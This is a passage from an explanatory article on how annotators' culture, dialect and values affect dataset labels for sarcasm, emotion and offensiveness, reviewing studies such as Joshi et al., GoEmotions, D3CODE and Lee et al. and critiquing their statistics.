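Some of this repetition could reflect the subject, since "how long" is a natural way to begin a question about duration. To check, Parmar and colleagues compared questions written with and without examples for two of the datasets, Quoref and MC-TACO. The dominant pattern was much less common when annotators had seen no examples, which is good evidence that the examples caused at least part of the repetition.

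The repetition also affected models. For seven of the datasets, Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed the pattern. The smaller models averaged 55.9 out of 100 on new questions with the pattern and 42.2 on questions without it. The larger models averaged 54.5 and 50.0. Training on all the questions narrowed the gap to 4 points for the smaller models and 1.4 for the larger ones.

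In DROP, a test of reasoning with numbers, 70% of the examples shown to annotators asked how many field goals, years, yards, points or touchdowns there were, and 62.5% of the annotators' own questions did the same. Apart from "years", these terms come from American football, so the pattern is partly cultural. The figures don't separate questions about years from the rest, and the passages annotators had to read may explain some of the pattern, but American football probably took up a good part of a test meant to measure arithmetic.

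Parmar and colleagues did not compare countries. Writing a question also leaves more room for imitation than choosing a label does, so any effect on labels would probably look different. If every example of hate speech in the instructions contains a slur, annotators may look for slurs and pass over a polite demand for expulsion. This is a reasonable extension of the findings, but the experiment did not test it.

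### Whose values the labels carry

Smart and colleagues' claim that instructions impose WEIRD categories is strongest when a detailed rule covers the case and someone checks the answers. An annotator who must choose one of six American racial categories will produce a label in American terms, wherever they live.

But a requester's rule does not necessarily reflect the values of the requester's society. Miceli and Posada describe an image from a task about racism that showed cartoon figures in Jewish skullcaps inside a heated oven. They considered it clearly antisemitic, as many Americans and Europeans would, but the requester had told annotators not to count such content as racist. That label would reflect one company's policy more than any national culture. The client for the petrol station video was a local Argentine corporation, so the annotators who tried to guess its wishes were not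 guessing at Western European or American values. "Requester's values" is the more accurate description, even if many requesters are in WEIRD countries.

The opposing argument is that no guideline removes interpretation. Röttger and colleagues accept this even for tasks that prescribe rules, because long legal definitions of hate speech still leave room for interpretation. They also describe Maarten Sap's work on Black American English more cautiously than Smart and colleagues do, saying that targeted prompts reduced the annotators' bias but did not definitively eliminate it.

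In the face project in Sofia, applying a precise rule still required the annotator's judgment. An email gave the client's boundary between "woman" and "old woman" as 65, and Ali applied it by zooming in on the skin around a person's eyes. Ali had to rely on a personal idea of what a 65-year-old looks like, and such ideas may well vary with the sun, work and diet where an annotator has lived.

Both arguments can be right about different items in the same dataset. Detailed, enforced rules probably settle most of the cases they describe. A short definition leaves much more to the annotator's judgment, as the British experiment found. Annotators who fear rejection may then guess the client's view instead of giving their own. An annotator in Caracas might guess what an American company finds hateful, perhaps from films, news and past rejections. The resulting label could differ from both Venezuelan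 and American opinion.

Repeating Röttger and colleagues' experiment with annotators in two countries would help separate these effects. If the two groups still labeled differently under the detailed guidelines, that would suggest differences in interpretation or missing knowledge.

Existing datasets usually contain labels without the reasons for them, so it is difficult to tell which labels followed a written rule and which ones annotators had to work out alone. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators normally do not record which guideline they relied on for each item, and cites only one earlier method, for detecting antisemitism, that required them to. Such a record would separate the two kinds of label, though it would not show when an annotator chose the right rule for a post but misunderstood the post.

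## Misread sarcasm, slang and references in text

Even with a precise rule, an annotator who misunderstands a post will label it wrongly. Sarcasm, slang and references to people or events are especially easy to misunderstand because the author means something definite that isn't clear from the words alone. Researchers can count these mistakes if they know what the author meant.

### Indian linguists and American sarcasm

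Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016) tested something very close to the inverse WEIRD dynamic in *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?*, eight years before Smart and colleagues named it. They had two Indian women relabel 2,278 tweets and 5,854 discussion forum posts that American annotators had already marked as sarcastic or not. Both women were professional linguists over 50, with more than 8,000 hours of annotation experience. Their exposure to American culture came only from international news.

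For example, the linguists read the tweet "Suns out and I'm working,#yay" differently from the Americans, who had marked it as sarcastic. The sarcasm depends on the unstated premise that sunshine is a treat and a sunny day at work is a waste, which makes the "yay" a complaint. The linguists understood every word but were not sure that a sunny day is pleasant, given the temperatures in India. Where sun means heat, a day at work could be welcome and the "yay" sincere.

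The linguists had a different difficulty with unfamiliar names. One writer was "sure that Terri Schiavo was fully aware" of what President Bush had done for her. Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose feeding tube became the subject of a national political fight, so the remark is bitterly ironic. The linguists had to look her up online, and their label still differed from the American one. They also consulted Urban Dictionary, a website that explains slang, and sometimes understood a term only after seeing it several times, so they had to go back and check earlier labels. Annotators who have seconds for each item could not work like this. A careful annotator who sees an unfamiliar name can at least recognize that they are missing something, but the tweet about the sun contains no such clue.

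Some of the missing knowledge was British rather than American. Another tweet predicted "free flowing football" from West Ham, a London club, with Carlton Cole and Carroll in attack. The linguists did not know the players, and many Americans would not have known them either.

Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with kappa:

| Pair compared | Tweets | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| The two linguists | 0.686 | 0.700 |
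| Linguist A and the American labels | 0.524 | 0.569 |
| Linguist B and the American labels | 0.508 | 0.288 |

The linguists agreed with each other more than either agreed with the Americans, which is what a shared cultural reading would produce. But on the forum posts, Linguist B's labels were much further from the Americans' than Linguist A's were. The two women share a nationality, profession and age group, so nationality cannot explain that difference.

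Surprisingly, the linguists more often saw sarcasm where the Americans saw none than missed it, although most of the published examples show them missing it. They missed 15% and 21% of the tweets that the Americans had marked as sarcastic, and raised false alarms on 22% and 20% of the tweets that the Americans considered sincere. Because there were far more sincere tweets (1,772 against 506), these percentages imply that about four in five disagreements on tweets were false alarms. On forum posts the linguists missed more of the sarcasm, 33% and 59%, but false alarms still made up over half of the disagreements.

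Joshi and colleagues report that the linguists became suspicious of every sentence they had to judge. Without more context, they could not tell whether "I have the worlds best neighbors!" was a joke or a compliment. An American asked to look for sarcasm might become suspicious too. The study had no new American annotators working under the same conditions, so it cannot separate the effect of culture from that of the task.

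### Did the Indian labels harm the classifier?

Joshi and colleagues then trained one classifier on the American labels and others on the linguists' labels, and tested them all against the American labels. One of their measures was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen sarcastic text higher than a randomly chosen sincere one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and guessing would give 0.5.

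When the classifiers were trained on Indian instead of American labels, their AUC fell from 0.816 to 0.771 on tweets and from 0.734 to 0.669 on forum posts. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the classifiers lost about 14% of their advantage over guessing on tweets and 28% on forum posts. Joshi and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the labels had not led to significant harm, because the p-values were 0.221 and 0.480. A p-value of 0.221 means that a fall at least this large would occur about 22% of the time if the source of the labels made no difference.

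That result doesn't settle the question. A test can miss a real effect when it has little data, and all the Indian labels came from two people. Joshi and colleagues do not name the test or say what it compared. It may have compared only a few summary scores, such as those from the five rounds of training and testing. If it had treated each tweet as a separate trial, the fall in accuracy from 80.5% to 74.1% would have been about five times its standard error, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Every measure also fell on both datasets.

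The drop in accuracy overstates the damage, though. A classifier that labeled every tweet sincere would have scored 78%, better than those trained on the linguists' labels. The linguists marked more tweets as sarcastic than the Americans did, so classifiers trained on their labels probably did too and lost accuracy as a result. AUC fell less, and it is the better measure here because it depends only on how a classifier ranks the texts.

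The comparison also favoured the American labels because the same annotators had supplied both the training and test labels. Training on one group of Americans' labels and testing on another's would probably have lowered the scores too. The classifiers used only the individual words in a text, so they could learn that "#yay" often signals sarcasm without any information about what sunshine or work means to people. A more capable model might learn more of the linguists' misreadings, or it might detect that some of them are inconsistent with the rest of the data.

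Joshi and colleagues tried to predict from a text's words whether Indian and American annotators would disagree about it, so that a requester could send Americans the texts likely to cause disagreement. They described the results as effective, but the AUC was 0.56 for tweets and 0.59 for forum posts, barely better than guessing. The predictor was right about 67% of tweets and 76% of forum posts. The Indian and American annotators agreed on about 80% and 87%, so always predicting agreement would have been more accurate.

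### Asking the author

A disagreement between Indian and American annotators does not show who was right. Joshi and colleagues treated the American labels as correct, but nobody had asked the people who wrote the tweets what they meant. *iSarcasm* (2019) argues that outsiders' labels may not reflect what a writer intended, so it collected first-party labels, which writers give to their own texts.

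*The Effect of Sociocultural Variables on Sarcasm Communication Online* (Oprea and Magdy, 2020) asked Twitter users for links to one sarcastic and three sincere tweets of their own. The users also had to explain the sarcasm and rewrite the tweet without it. One wrote of making "pretty valuable contributions to Science" after spending over an hour on a font for a poster, and explained that this had been procrastination. Labels that people give their own tweets can still be wrong, since people may misremember or submit anything to get paid. Oprea and Magdy had a linguist remove obvious noise.

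First-party labels show how often people misread sarcasm in their own language. For *Sarcasm Detection is Way Too Easy!* (2022), Abu Farha, Wilson and colleagues had native speakers label 1,400 English and 1,400 Arabic texts and compared their answers with the authors'. They scored the annotators with F1, which combines precision (the share of texts marked as sarcastic that really were) with recall (the share of sarcastic texts that the annotator found):

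F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Individual annotators averaged 0.523 in English and 0.525 in Arabic, where 1 would be perfect. Taking the majority vote of five people raised the scores to 0.613 and 0.665. In English, the majority missed 39 of the 200 sarcastic texts and wrongly marked 164 of the 1,200 sincere ones as sarcastic, including "Well this is awesome news to wake up to!" Native speakers made the same kind of error as the Indian linguists, again mistaking sincere texts for sarcasm more often than they missed sarcasm. Much of what Joshi and colleagues observed may be how people ordinarily behave when told to look for sarcasm.

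Oprea and Magdy tested which differences between author and annotator matter. They collected 240 tweets from British women and American men aged 25 to 34. For each tweet, one group of annotators matched the author's gender, age group and country and spoke English natively. The other groups each differed in just one of these respects.

Fluent but non-native speakers had lower precision than matched annotators on both the women's tweets (0.491 against 0.648) and the men's (0.355 against 0.460). Their recall was about the same or slightly higher, so they found the sarcasm but also labelled more sincere tweets as sarcastic. Women over 45 made the same kind of error on the younger women's tweets, but age had no such effect on the men's tweets. Joshi and colleagues' linguists were both over 50, so age may have contributed to their false alarms.

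In a second round, annotators received links to the tweets, so they could see the author's profile and surrounding posts. The F1 of non-native speakers rose from 0.549 to 0.591 on the women's tweets and from 0.430 to 0.506 on the men's. Matched annotators hardly improved, so context appears to replace some of the knowledge that outsiders lack. The remaining difference on the women's tweets, 0.591 against 0.640, was not statistically significant, but with only 30 sarcastic tweets from the women, the experiment could easily have missed a small gap.

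This evidence is only partly relevant to India. Oprea and Magdy compared only Britain and the United States and found no significant effect of switching between them, although their abstract lists country as an influence. Non-native speakers are also a poor proxy for Indians who grew up speaking English, who may not recognize the references even though they know the language.

In *EPIC*, Frenda, Basile and colleagues (2023) collected short online conversations from Australia, India, Ireland, Britain and the United States and recruited annotators from the same five countries to judge irony. Perceptions varied with nationality and generation, even though annotators saw each reply together with the post it answered. According to *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025), which reused the data, 74 people supplied 14,172 labels for 3,000 conversations. That is about one label per nationality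 for each conversation, which is enough to compare groups overall but not to say how Indians read a particular joke.

*Does Anyone See the Irony Here?*, a linguistic analysis of models trained on the same kind of labels, suggests that classifiers can learn these differences. Models trained on American and Australian annotators' labels were more likely to label a text ironic when it expressed negative sentiment. These studies compare annotators with one another, not with the people who wrote the texts, so they can show that nationalities differ but not which of them misread a text.

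### Arabic speakers and one another's dialects

Differences in dialect offer another test, because people can share a language and still miss one another's expressions. Abu Farha and Magdy (2022), in *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, used 1,400 Arabic sentences whose authors had stated both the dialect and whether they were being sarcastic. Five annotators labelled each sentence, from a pool of 11 Egyptian, six Levantine, four Maghrebi (North African) speakers and one Gulf speaker. Their F1 scores for sarcasm were:

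| Dialect of the text (number of sarcastic sentences) | Egyptian annotators | Levantine annotators | Gulf annotator | Maghrebi annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian (131) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Levantine (22) | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Gulf (10) | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Maghrebi (21) | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Modern Standard Arabic (16) | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

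Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that annotators tend to do better on their own dialect, and recommend hiring native speakers of each dialect. The table gives this limited support. Egyptian and Levantine speakers did no better than others on text in their own dialects, and no group had the sole highest score on its own dialect. Each group scored higher on some dialects than on others, but this may partly reflect how common sarcasm was in each, because F1 tends to be higher where sarcasm is more common. Sarcasm made up 39% of the Maghrebi sentences, 25% of the Egyptian ones and 6% of the Gulf ones, and every group scored lower on the Gulf sentences than on the other two.

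The gaps are larger between distant regions. Egyptian annotators scored 0.53 on Maghrebi text, while Maghrebi speakers scored 0.74. On Gulf text, Egyptian annotators scored 0.27 and Maghrebi annotators 0.22, while the Gulf speaker scored 0.40. The Gulf comparison is the part of the study that most resembles inverse WEIRD annotation, because the Gulf states are wealthy and Egypt and most of North Africa are not. However, it used only ten sarcastic sentences and one Gulf annotator, too few to measure the size of the effect.

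The annotators also had to name each sentence's dialect, and their answers show that people easily miss gaps in their own knowledge. Egyptian speakers identified 55% of the Gulf sentences and 58% of the Levantine ones as Egyptian. In most cases, annotators detected sarcasm better when they identified the dialect correctly. Asking people which dialects they know may not screen them reliably. Maghrebi speakers who said they knew Levantine scored 0.29 on it, while those who said they did not scored 0.41.

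Native speakers can agree about sarcasm. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), people who shared a language and culture labelled 436 items in Yorùbá, a West African language, with a kappa of 0.766. But no outsiders labelled the same items for comparison. A high kappa also does not prove that annotators understood the author. The two Indian linguists reached 0.700 on American forum posts that they often read differently from Americans.

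### GoEmotions and the check by Surge AI

GoEmotions is a much larger dataset, with 58,009 Reddit comments and 82 annotators. Demszky and colleagues, mostly at Google, describe all 82 as native English speakers from India. Three annotators labeled each comment, and two more did so if no two of the first three agreed on an emotion. They saw each comment by itself, without its author or subreddit (the themed forum where it appeared).

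A footnote in the paper justifies using Indian annotators by citing an earlier finding that Indian and American English speakers judge emotion along largely the same dimensions. That finding concerned the sound of speech, which has no slang or political references to decode. Two people can share a concept of amusement and hear it equally well in a voice, yet only one of them may recognise a written joke. The finding is a reason to expect the emotion categories to make sense in India, but not to expect Indian annotators to understand what they read on Reddit.

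The instructions probably led annotators to choose "neutral" for some comments they lacked the knowledge to understand. Annotators were supposed to choose that label if they were not certain that a comment expressed any emotion, so a person who did not recognise a joke would be following the rules by recording that it had none. Annotators could also tick a box for comments that were unclear or especially hard to label, but they did so for only 1.6%. They may have found the rest easy, or they may not have noticed what they were missing.

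In a 2021 blog post, two members of Demszky's team cited annotator agreement as evidence of quality, since at least two annotators had chosen the same emotion for 94% of the comments. Surge AI challenged this in 2022 by asking its own annotators whether the published labels on 1,000 random comments were reasonably accurate. They found serious errors in 308. A random sample of this size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so sampling error matters less than who judged the labels and why the errors occurred.

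Surge AI blamed the missing context and the annotators' unfamiliarity with American English and culture. Its own examples suggest a wider range of causes:

| Comment | Published label | What the annotator needed | Would the subreddit or thread have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "his traps hide the fucking sun" | Neutral and anger | To know that "traps" are shoulder muscles | Yes, it came from a bodybuilding forum |
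| "KAMALA 2020!!!!!!" | Neutral | To recognise support for the politician Kamala Harris | Probably |
| "Hi dying, I'm dad!" | Neutral | To know a stock joke about taking "I'm dying" literally | Partly |
| "hell yeah my brother" | Annoyance | To know that mild swearing can be friendly | Perhaps |
| "These 2 are repulsive little kids" | Approval | Only ordinary English | No |

An American who had never lifted weights could also mislabel the first comment. Any competent English speaker should get the last one right, so that error is more likely to come from haste or a wrong click than from culture. The cultural explanation fits the comments in between better. The clearest pattern among Surge AI's examples is that annotators repeatedly labelled enthusiastic swearing as anger or annoyance, consistently enough for a classifier to learn the error.

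Surge AI also had a commercial interest in the result. In its post, the company promotes its workforce of American English speakers who use Reddit heavily, and calls Google's annotators "non-fluent" without evidence, although the paper describes them as native speakers. The company did not have Americans label the same comments without context and check their labels in the same way. It also did not give Indian annotators the full thread. The 308 errors are good evidence that many GoEmotions labels are poor, but not of how many errors were due to the annotators' nationality.

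### How often closer annotators get emotions wrong

Later studies give some idea of how many errors would remain if annotators were more like the people who wrote the text. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues had 123 social media users in the United States submit and label 729 of their own posts using the GoEmotions categories. Six other people then labelled each post. Three matched the writer's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these.

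The matched annotators had an average F1 of 0.32 and the others 0.28, so similarity helped only slightly, and both groups were usually far from the author's own answer. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and reported love, excitement and optimism, which few strangers would guess in full. The scoring was strict, since choosing joy when the author chose excitement counted as an error. Some authors also called a post neutral when its wording was clearly emotional. Li and colleagues did not compare countries, but they found that many of the worst mismatches involved Reddit posts without their surrounding discussion, which supports Surge AI's complaint about context.

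Annotators make many errors even on a simpler task. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) reanalysed 1,001 short descriptions people wrote of events that had made them feel one of seven emotions. Annotators read the descriptions with the emotion's name removed and chose the wrong emotion for 27.8% of the men's and 23.6% of the women's. Majority voting reduced these rates to 23.4% and 18.2%. The rates are not directly comparable with Surge AI's 31%, because Surge AI asked only whether a label was reasonable and GoEmotions had 28 categories. But they make it unlikely that hiring Americans would have removed most of the difference between GoEmotions labels and what the writers felt.

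Missing context also makes comments harder to label. *Emo Pillars* (2025) cites an analysis of GoEmotions which found that more labels fit a comment when readers do not see the surrounding conversation. Some published labels may therefore be reasonable readings of an isolated comment and seem wrong only to someone who knows the thread.

### Models as readers

Language models can now do some of this work. In Li and colleagues' study, the majority vote of five models from 2024 reached an F1 of 0.40 against the emotions that the writers themselves had reported, better than either group of people. Most of the advantage came from recall, meaning that the models identified more of the reported emotions.

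*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) describes an attempt to repair existing labels. The researchers selected suspicious items from three emotion datasets and had a language model review them, showing it the text, the assigned labels and the available categories. The review changed the labels of 31 GoEmotions training comments, and results on that dataset then improved slightly on all three measures. After similar revisions, results got worse for the BRIGHTER dataset and were mixed for XED. Changing 31 comments in a dataset of 58,000 could hardly have had a large effect. Because the researchers selected suspicious cases, the experiment does not provide a new estimate of GoEmotions' error rate. The model also saw no more of the Reddit thread than the Indian annotators had.

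Replacing Indian annotators with a model may move the problem to other texts. In *Nek Minit*, Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025) cite the joke about working on a sunny day as one that Indian English speakers might not recognise, but they tested whether models miss sarcasm in Indian English. They gave two small open models 150 sarcastic texts each in American, Australian and Indian English. Google's Gemma recognised 97% of the American texts, 70% of the Australian ones and 59% of the Indian ones. The texts came from different datasets and varied in length, so some of this gap may reflect difficulty rather than culture.

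Telling Gemma which country a text came from raised its score on Indian English only from 59% to 61%. Letting it look up what it did not know on the web raised the score to 85%, and a prompt that made it reason through the context and the writer's intention produced a score of 91%. Without these aids, Gemma asked for more context on 43 of the 150 Indian texts. GoEmotions annotators could approximate that answer only by ticking the box for difficult comments. Every text in the experiment was sarcastic, so a model that labelled everything sarcastic would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show how often Gemma sees sarcasm where there is none, the error that both the Indian linguists and native English speakers made most often.

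## Different standards for what counts as offensive

Annotators who understand a post equally well may still have different standards of politeness, blasphemy or prejudice, and so disagree about whether it is offensive. The post's writer can tell researchers whether it was sarcastic, but cannot settle that disagreement.

### Hate speech in five English-speaking countries

For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) had 1,061 annotators in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States mark the same 1,580 English posts as hateful or not. An existing, mostly American dataset supplied 980 of the posts. The rest were Reddit and YouTube comments, 150 from each of the other four countries. Five annotators per country judged each post, and their majority vote became the country's label. The annotators were told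 to judge from their own cultural perspective and to consider how people of their nationality would see the post. Asking people to speak for their country may have enlarged the differences between countries.

The majority labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. Five majority votes can easily differ on a borderline post even without any cultural difference, so Lee and colleagues also shuffled the annotators into groups of mixed nationality for comparison. Two mixed groups agreed on about 81% of posts, while two countries agreed on 78.8% on average. Sorting people by country therefore lowered agreement by only about two percentage points. This somewhat understates the effect of nationality, since the mixed groups also contained national differences. Agreement also varied considerably between pairs of countries, with Australia and Britain agreeing on 83.7% of posts and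 Singapore and South Africa on 74.0%.

Lee and colleagues then compared each country pair's agreement with an index of cultural distance based on surveys of national values. Countries further apart on the index tended to agree less (correlation −0.658). This is weak evidence because it rests on only ten pairs. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.91 to −0.05, or from a very strong relationship to almost none. The pairs are not independent, because they all come from the same five countries.

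Singapore accounts for most of the pattern. The four pairs of countries that include it have distances between 2.2 and 3.8, while the other six are all below 0.5. Singapore's labels also differed most from everyone else's. But if one of the five countries had stood out for an unrelated reason, there was a one-in-five chance that it would be Singapore. Recruitment and age are both possible reasons. Lee and colleagues recruited annotators from the five countries through three different platforms, and people in their twenties made up 73% of the South African annotators but only 3% of the American ones.

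The study provides even less evidence about lower-income countries. Of its five countries, only South Africa is below the World Bank's high-income threshold, and the study had no participants from the main annotation hubs, such as India, Kenya and the Philippines.

Some of the disagreement probably arose because annotators misunderstood posts, not because they had different standards. Two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 posts on which countries differed. They attributed 44% of the disagreement to ambiguity, including sarcasm, and 38% to subjective reactions, such as political opinions or sensitivity to swearing. They inferred these reasons from the posts without asking the annotators. One post joked that the trees in Harlem were there "for free public transit". This is a racist comparison of Black people to monkeys, but readers need to know that Harlem is a historically Black part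 of New York to recognise it. The post was labelled hateful in four countries but not in South Africa. Since 77% of the South African annotators were Black, they are more likely to have missed the American reference than to have been more tolerant of racism.

### Where annotators find more posts offensive

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covered much more of the world, with 4,309 participants in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. They rated 4,554 English comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". About half of the participants were in nine lower-income countries, including Egypt, India, Nigeria and Brazil. The comments came from datasets published by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. Jigsaw's own annotators had disagreed on half of the comments, so regions would probably differ less on ordinary posts.

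*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2024), a companion analysis by the same team, reports average offensiveness ratings by region. They were highest in the Arab region (1.19) and Latin America (1.13), and lowest in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" of China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam (both 0.80). The scale appears to have run from 0 to 4, so the widest gap between regions was about 0.4 of a point. Raters in the Arab region, Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian region all found the comments more offensive than those in North America, Western Europe, Oceania and the Sinosphere did. If this holds for annotation in general, moving the work to lower-income countries would tend to make labels stricter, and a model trained on them would flag some posts that most Americans would not.

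But the pattern does not follow income closely. More than half of the participants in the Arab region lived in Qatar or the United Arab Emirates, both rich countries. The strictest countries, Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina, were all below the high-income threshold at the time, but so was China, the most lenient. Davani and colleagues tested whether people in countries culturally closer to the United States gave lower ratings. With all countries included, the relationship was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), but without China it was (p = 0.005). The team had some reason to distrust the Chinese sample, because two-thirds of its participants were between 30 and 50, but a finding that depends on excluding one country is tentative.

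Half of the participants also received a one-sentence definition of extremely offensive language. Regional differences were somewhat smaller in this group but remained significant. D3CODE did not test detailed guidelines, which had worked far better than a short definition in Röttger and colleagues' British experiment.

Comments that mentioned religious groups, gay people or transgender people divided the regions more than other comments did. These three were among the most divisive:

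| Comment | Regions where the majority found it offensive | Regions where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Blames feminism for transgender athletes and students | Arab, Latin America, North America, Oceania | Indian, Sinosphere, sub-Saharan Africa, Western Europe |
| Argues that public support for same-sex marriage does not change God's law | Arab, Indian, Latin America, North America | Oceania, Sinosphere, sub-Saharan Africa, Western Europe |
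| Mocks Trump supporters for defending a "child predator Christian" | Indian, Latin America, Oceania, sub-Saharan Africa | Arab, North America, Sinosphere, Western Europe |

None of these splits separates poorer regions from richer ones. On two of the three comments, North Americans sided with the Arab region against Western Europe. Only about four people from each region judged each comment, so one different participant could have reversed some of the regional verdicts.

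There is less evidence on other topics. Davani and colleagues did not compare castes because they used only categories recognised everywhere, and they note that English comments probably contain little about groups specific to one region. Lee and colleagues' posts show that countries can disagree about race, but not that lower-income countries are consistently stricter or more lenient. Lee and colleagues also list swearing among the most common reasons for disagreement, and GoEmotions' Indian annotators repeatedly mistook friendly swearing for anger. Neither finding shows that people in lower-income countries object to swearing more.

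Participants could also answer that they did not understand a comment. Those in North America, Western Europe and Oceania gave this answer about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. Nigerians probably did not understand comments about American politics better than Americans did. They may have been less willing to admit confusion, or they may not have noticed what they were missing, like the Egyptian annotators who mistook Gulf Arabic for their own dialect. Some ratings that seem to reflect a different standard may therefore result from misreading the comment.

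Stricter ratings may already have influenced Perspective API, Google's widely used automatic toxicity detector. Davani and colleagues compared its scores with each region's majority labels. The scores correlated most with labels from Latin America and the Arab region, and least with those from Oceania and the Sinosphere. They suggested that this was because many crowdsourced annotators live in the Global South. The low correlation with North American labels concerned them because they assumed that North American websites were the main users of the English version. If their explanation is right, this is an inverse WEIRD effect in a working product, but they did not trace who had labelled Perspective's training data. The tool also measures toxicity, which Jigsaw defines differently from offensiveness.

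Chatbots, by contrast, seem to agree more with American annotators. In Lee and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 matched the American labels on 80.6% of posts and the Singaporean ones on 74.7%. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), by Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, describes a similar result from *Multi3Hate* (2025), in which annotators from five countries judged the same memes and the models agreed most with the Americans. This fits the contrast Smart and colleagues drew between the slant of training text and the slant of labels.

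### Countries differ, but individuals differ more

For *Online Hate Interpretation Varies by Country, but More by Individual* (2018), Joni Salminen and colleagues collected 18,125 toxicity ratings of the same comments from crowdsourced annotators in 50 countries. Ratings differed more between individuals than between countries. The differences between countries were highly statistically significant, though with so many ratings even small differences can be.

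In D3CODE, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for differences between countries and 0.7% for differences between regions. The rest came from the comments themselves and from unexplained variation. Knowing that an annotator is Nigerian is therefore of very little help in predicting how strict that person will be.

Moral values explained some of the individual variation. Participants filled in a questionnaire with 36 statements about six kinds of moral concern. Two of these helped to explain the regional differences: care, the wish to protect others from harm, and purity, the avoidance of bodily and spiritual contamination. People who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For purity, the increase was 0.05. Davani and colleagues concluded that individuals' values mattered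 more than national ones. However, their estimate for a country's average level of care was larger, at 0.27. With only 21 countries, that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero, but national values may still matter.

These results undermine the idea that a single annotator's label reflects a national culture. They are weaker evidence against the inverse WEIRD claim when a requester hires many annotators in one place, because combining their ratings cancels out much of the individual variation but not a tendency they share. By D3CODE's figures, averaging the ratings of about 11 people from one country would shrink the individual variation to the size of the variation between countries and regions. A model trained on the work of thousands of people averages over far more. If all of them came from a country where people tend to judge more content offensive, the model's threshold for offensiveness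 could shift slightly but consistently.

The 2.9% also reflects only how strict or lenient each country is overall. If Egyptians were stricter than Americans about religion but more relaxed about insults to politicians, the two differences could cancel out in Egypt's average. They would then appear as unexplained variation.

There is some evidence that an annotator's nationality matters little on average but can decide the label for a minority of items. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) screened 1,062 records and found only eight safety datasets with both demographic and geographic information about annotators. They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey. On average, an annotator's zone explained about 5% of the variation between annotators, roughly as much as age, gender and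 ethnicity together. In Lee and colleagues' hate speech data, the zone did not significantly improve predictions once the model allowed for differences between individuals. Yet Saakyan and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of items across the datasets were culturally sensitive. A pool of annotators without enough cultural variety would probably label these items safe, although people from some cultures consider them unsafe.

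Those items are probably not the most extreme ones. *Online hate ratings vary by extremes* (Salminen, Almerekhi and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up on 1,133 comments, found that people agreed more at the two ends of a hate scale than in the middle. An annotator's background can also affect how they react to particular words without changing how strict they are overall. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed four datasets of harmful language. In two of them, neither of which recorded country, no annotator characteristic predicted ratings by itself once the analysis allowed for individual differences. But in one of the two, hateful words changed older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'.

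Standards also vary within countries. *AfriHate* (2025) notes that "Aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For *GENDIS* (2026), Koch, Tonneau and colleagues had three annotators each from India, Kenya and Nigeria label 3,200 YouTube comments from their own country. The annotators decided whether each comment referred to gender and, if so, whether the reference was negative, positive or neutral. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.77 in India, 0.72 in Kenya and 0.47 in Nigeria. Comments such as "man must hustle" could be read as a description, praise or a stereotype. Because each country had only three annotators, the low Nigerian figure may reflect those individuals more than Nigeria, but it still shows that hiring local annotators does not guarantee agreement.

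### Whose standard should decide

Davani and colleagues decline to treat any culture's labels as more correct than another's. That is reasonable for researchers, but a company has to decide whether to hide a post. It could follow the standards of the author's community, the people targeted, the platform's users or a written policy. This choice could affect whether the company hides the comment about God's law. Its author asked whether growing American support for adultery, in which the author included abortion, same-sex marriage and "even theft", could change divine law.

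**The author's community.** Other conservative Christians would probably see the comment as an ordinary statement of doctrine and label it inoffensive. But if the author's community is the whole United States, the best available evidence is D3CODE's North American annotators, most of whom found it offensive. Judging posts by the norms of the people who wrote them protects speech that outsiders misread, such as friendly insults or Black American English. It can also excuse prejudices that a community does not notice in itself. One Singaporean post in Lee and colleagues' dataset called the "holier than thou" attitude of Malays "kinda sickening". Australian and British annotators labelled it hateful, but Singaporeans did not. Malays are a mostly Muslim minority in Singapore, and only 5% of the Singaporean annotators were Muslim. Five of those annotators picked at random would include no Muslims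 more than three-quarters of the time.

One standard is the judgment of the people targeted. The case for it is that they bear the harm and are more likely to recognise a coded insult. Many gay Americans would presumably object to a list that puts their marriages next to theft, but D3CODE cannot confirm this because the team considered sexual orientation too sensitive to ask about. *ModelCitizens* (2025) applied this standard by collecting six ratings per post from American annotators, three of them from the group the post was about.

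Members of a group can disagree with each other, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes for slurs that some members have reclaimed. A post can also have targets on both sides of an argument. Some Christians, for example, would feel insulted if a platform removed the comment about God's law. Where a company does adopt this standard, membership of the group matters more than nationality, so a straight annotator in Ohio is as much an outsider as one in Lagos.

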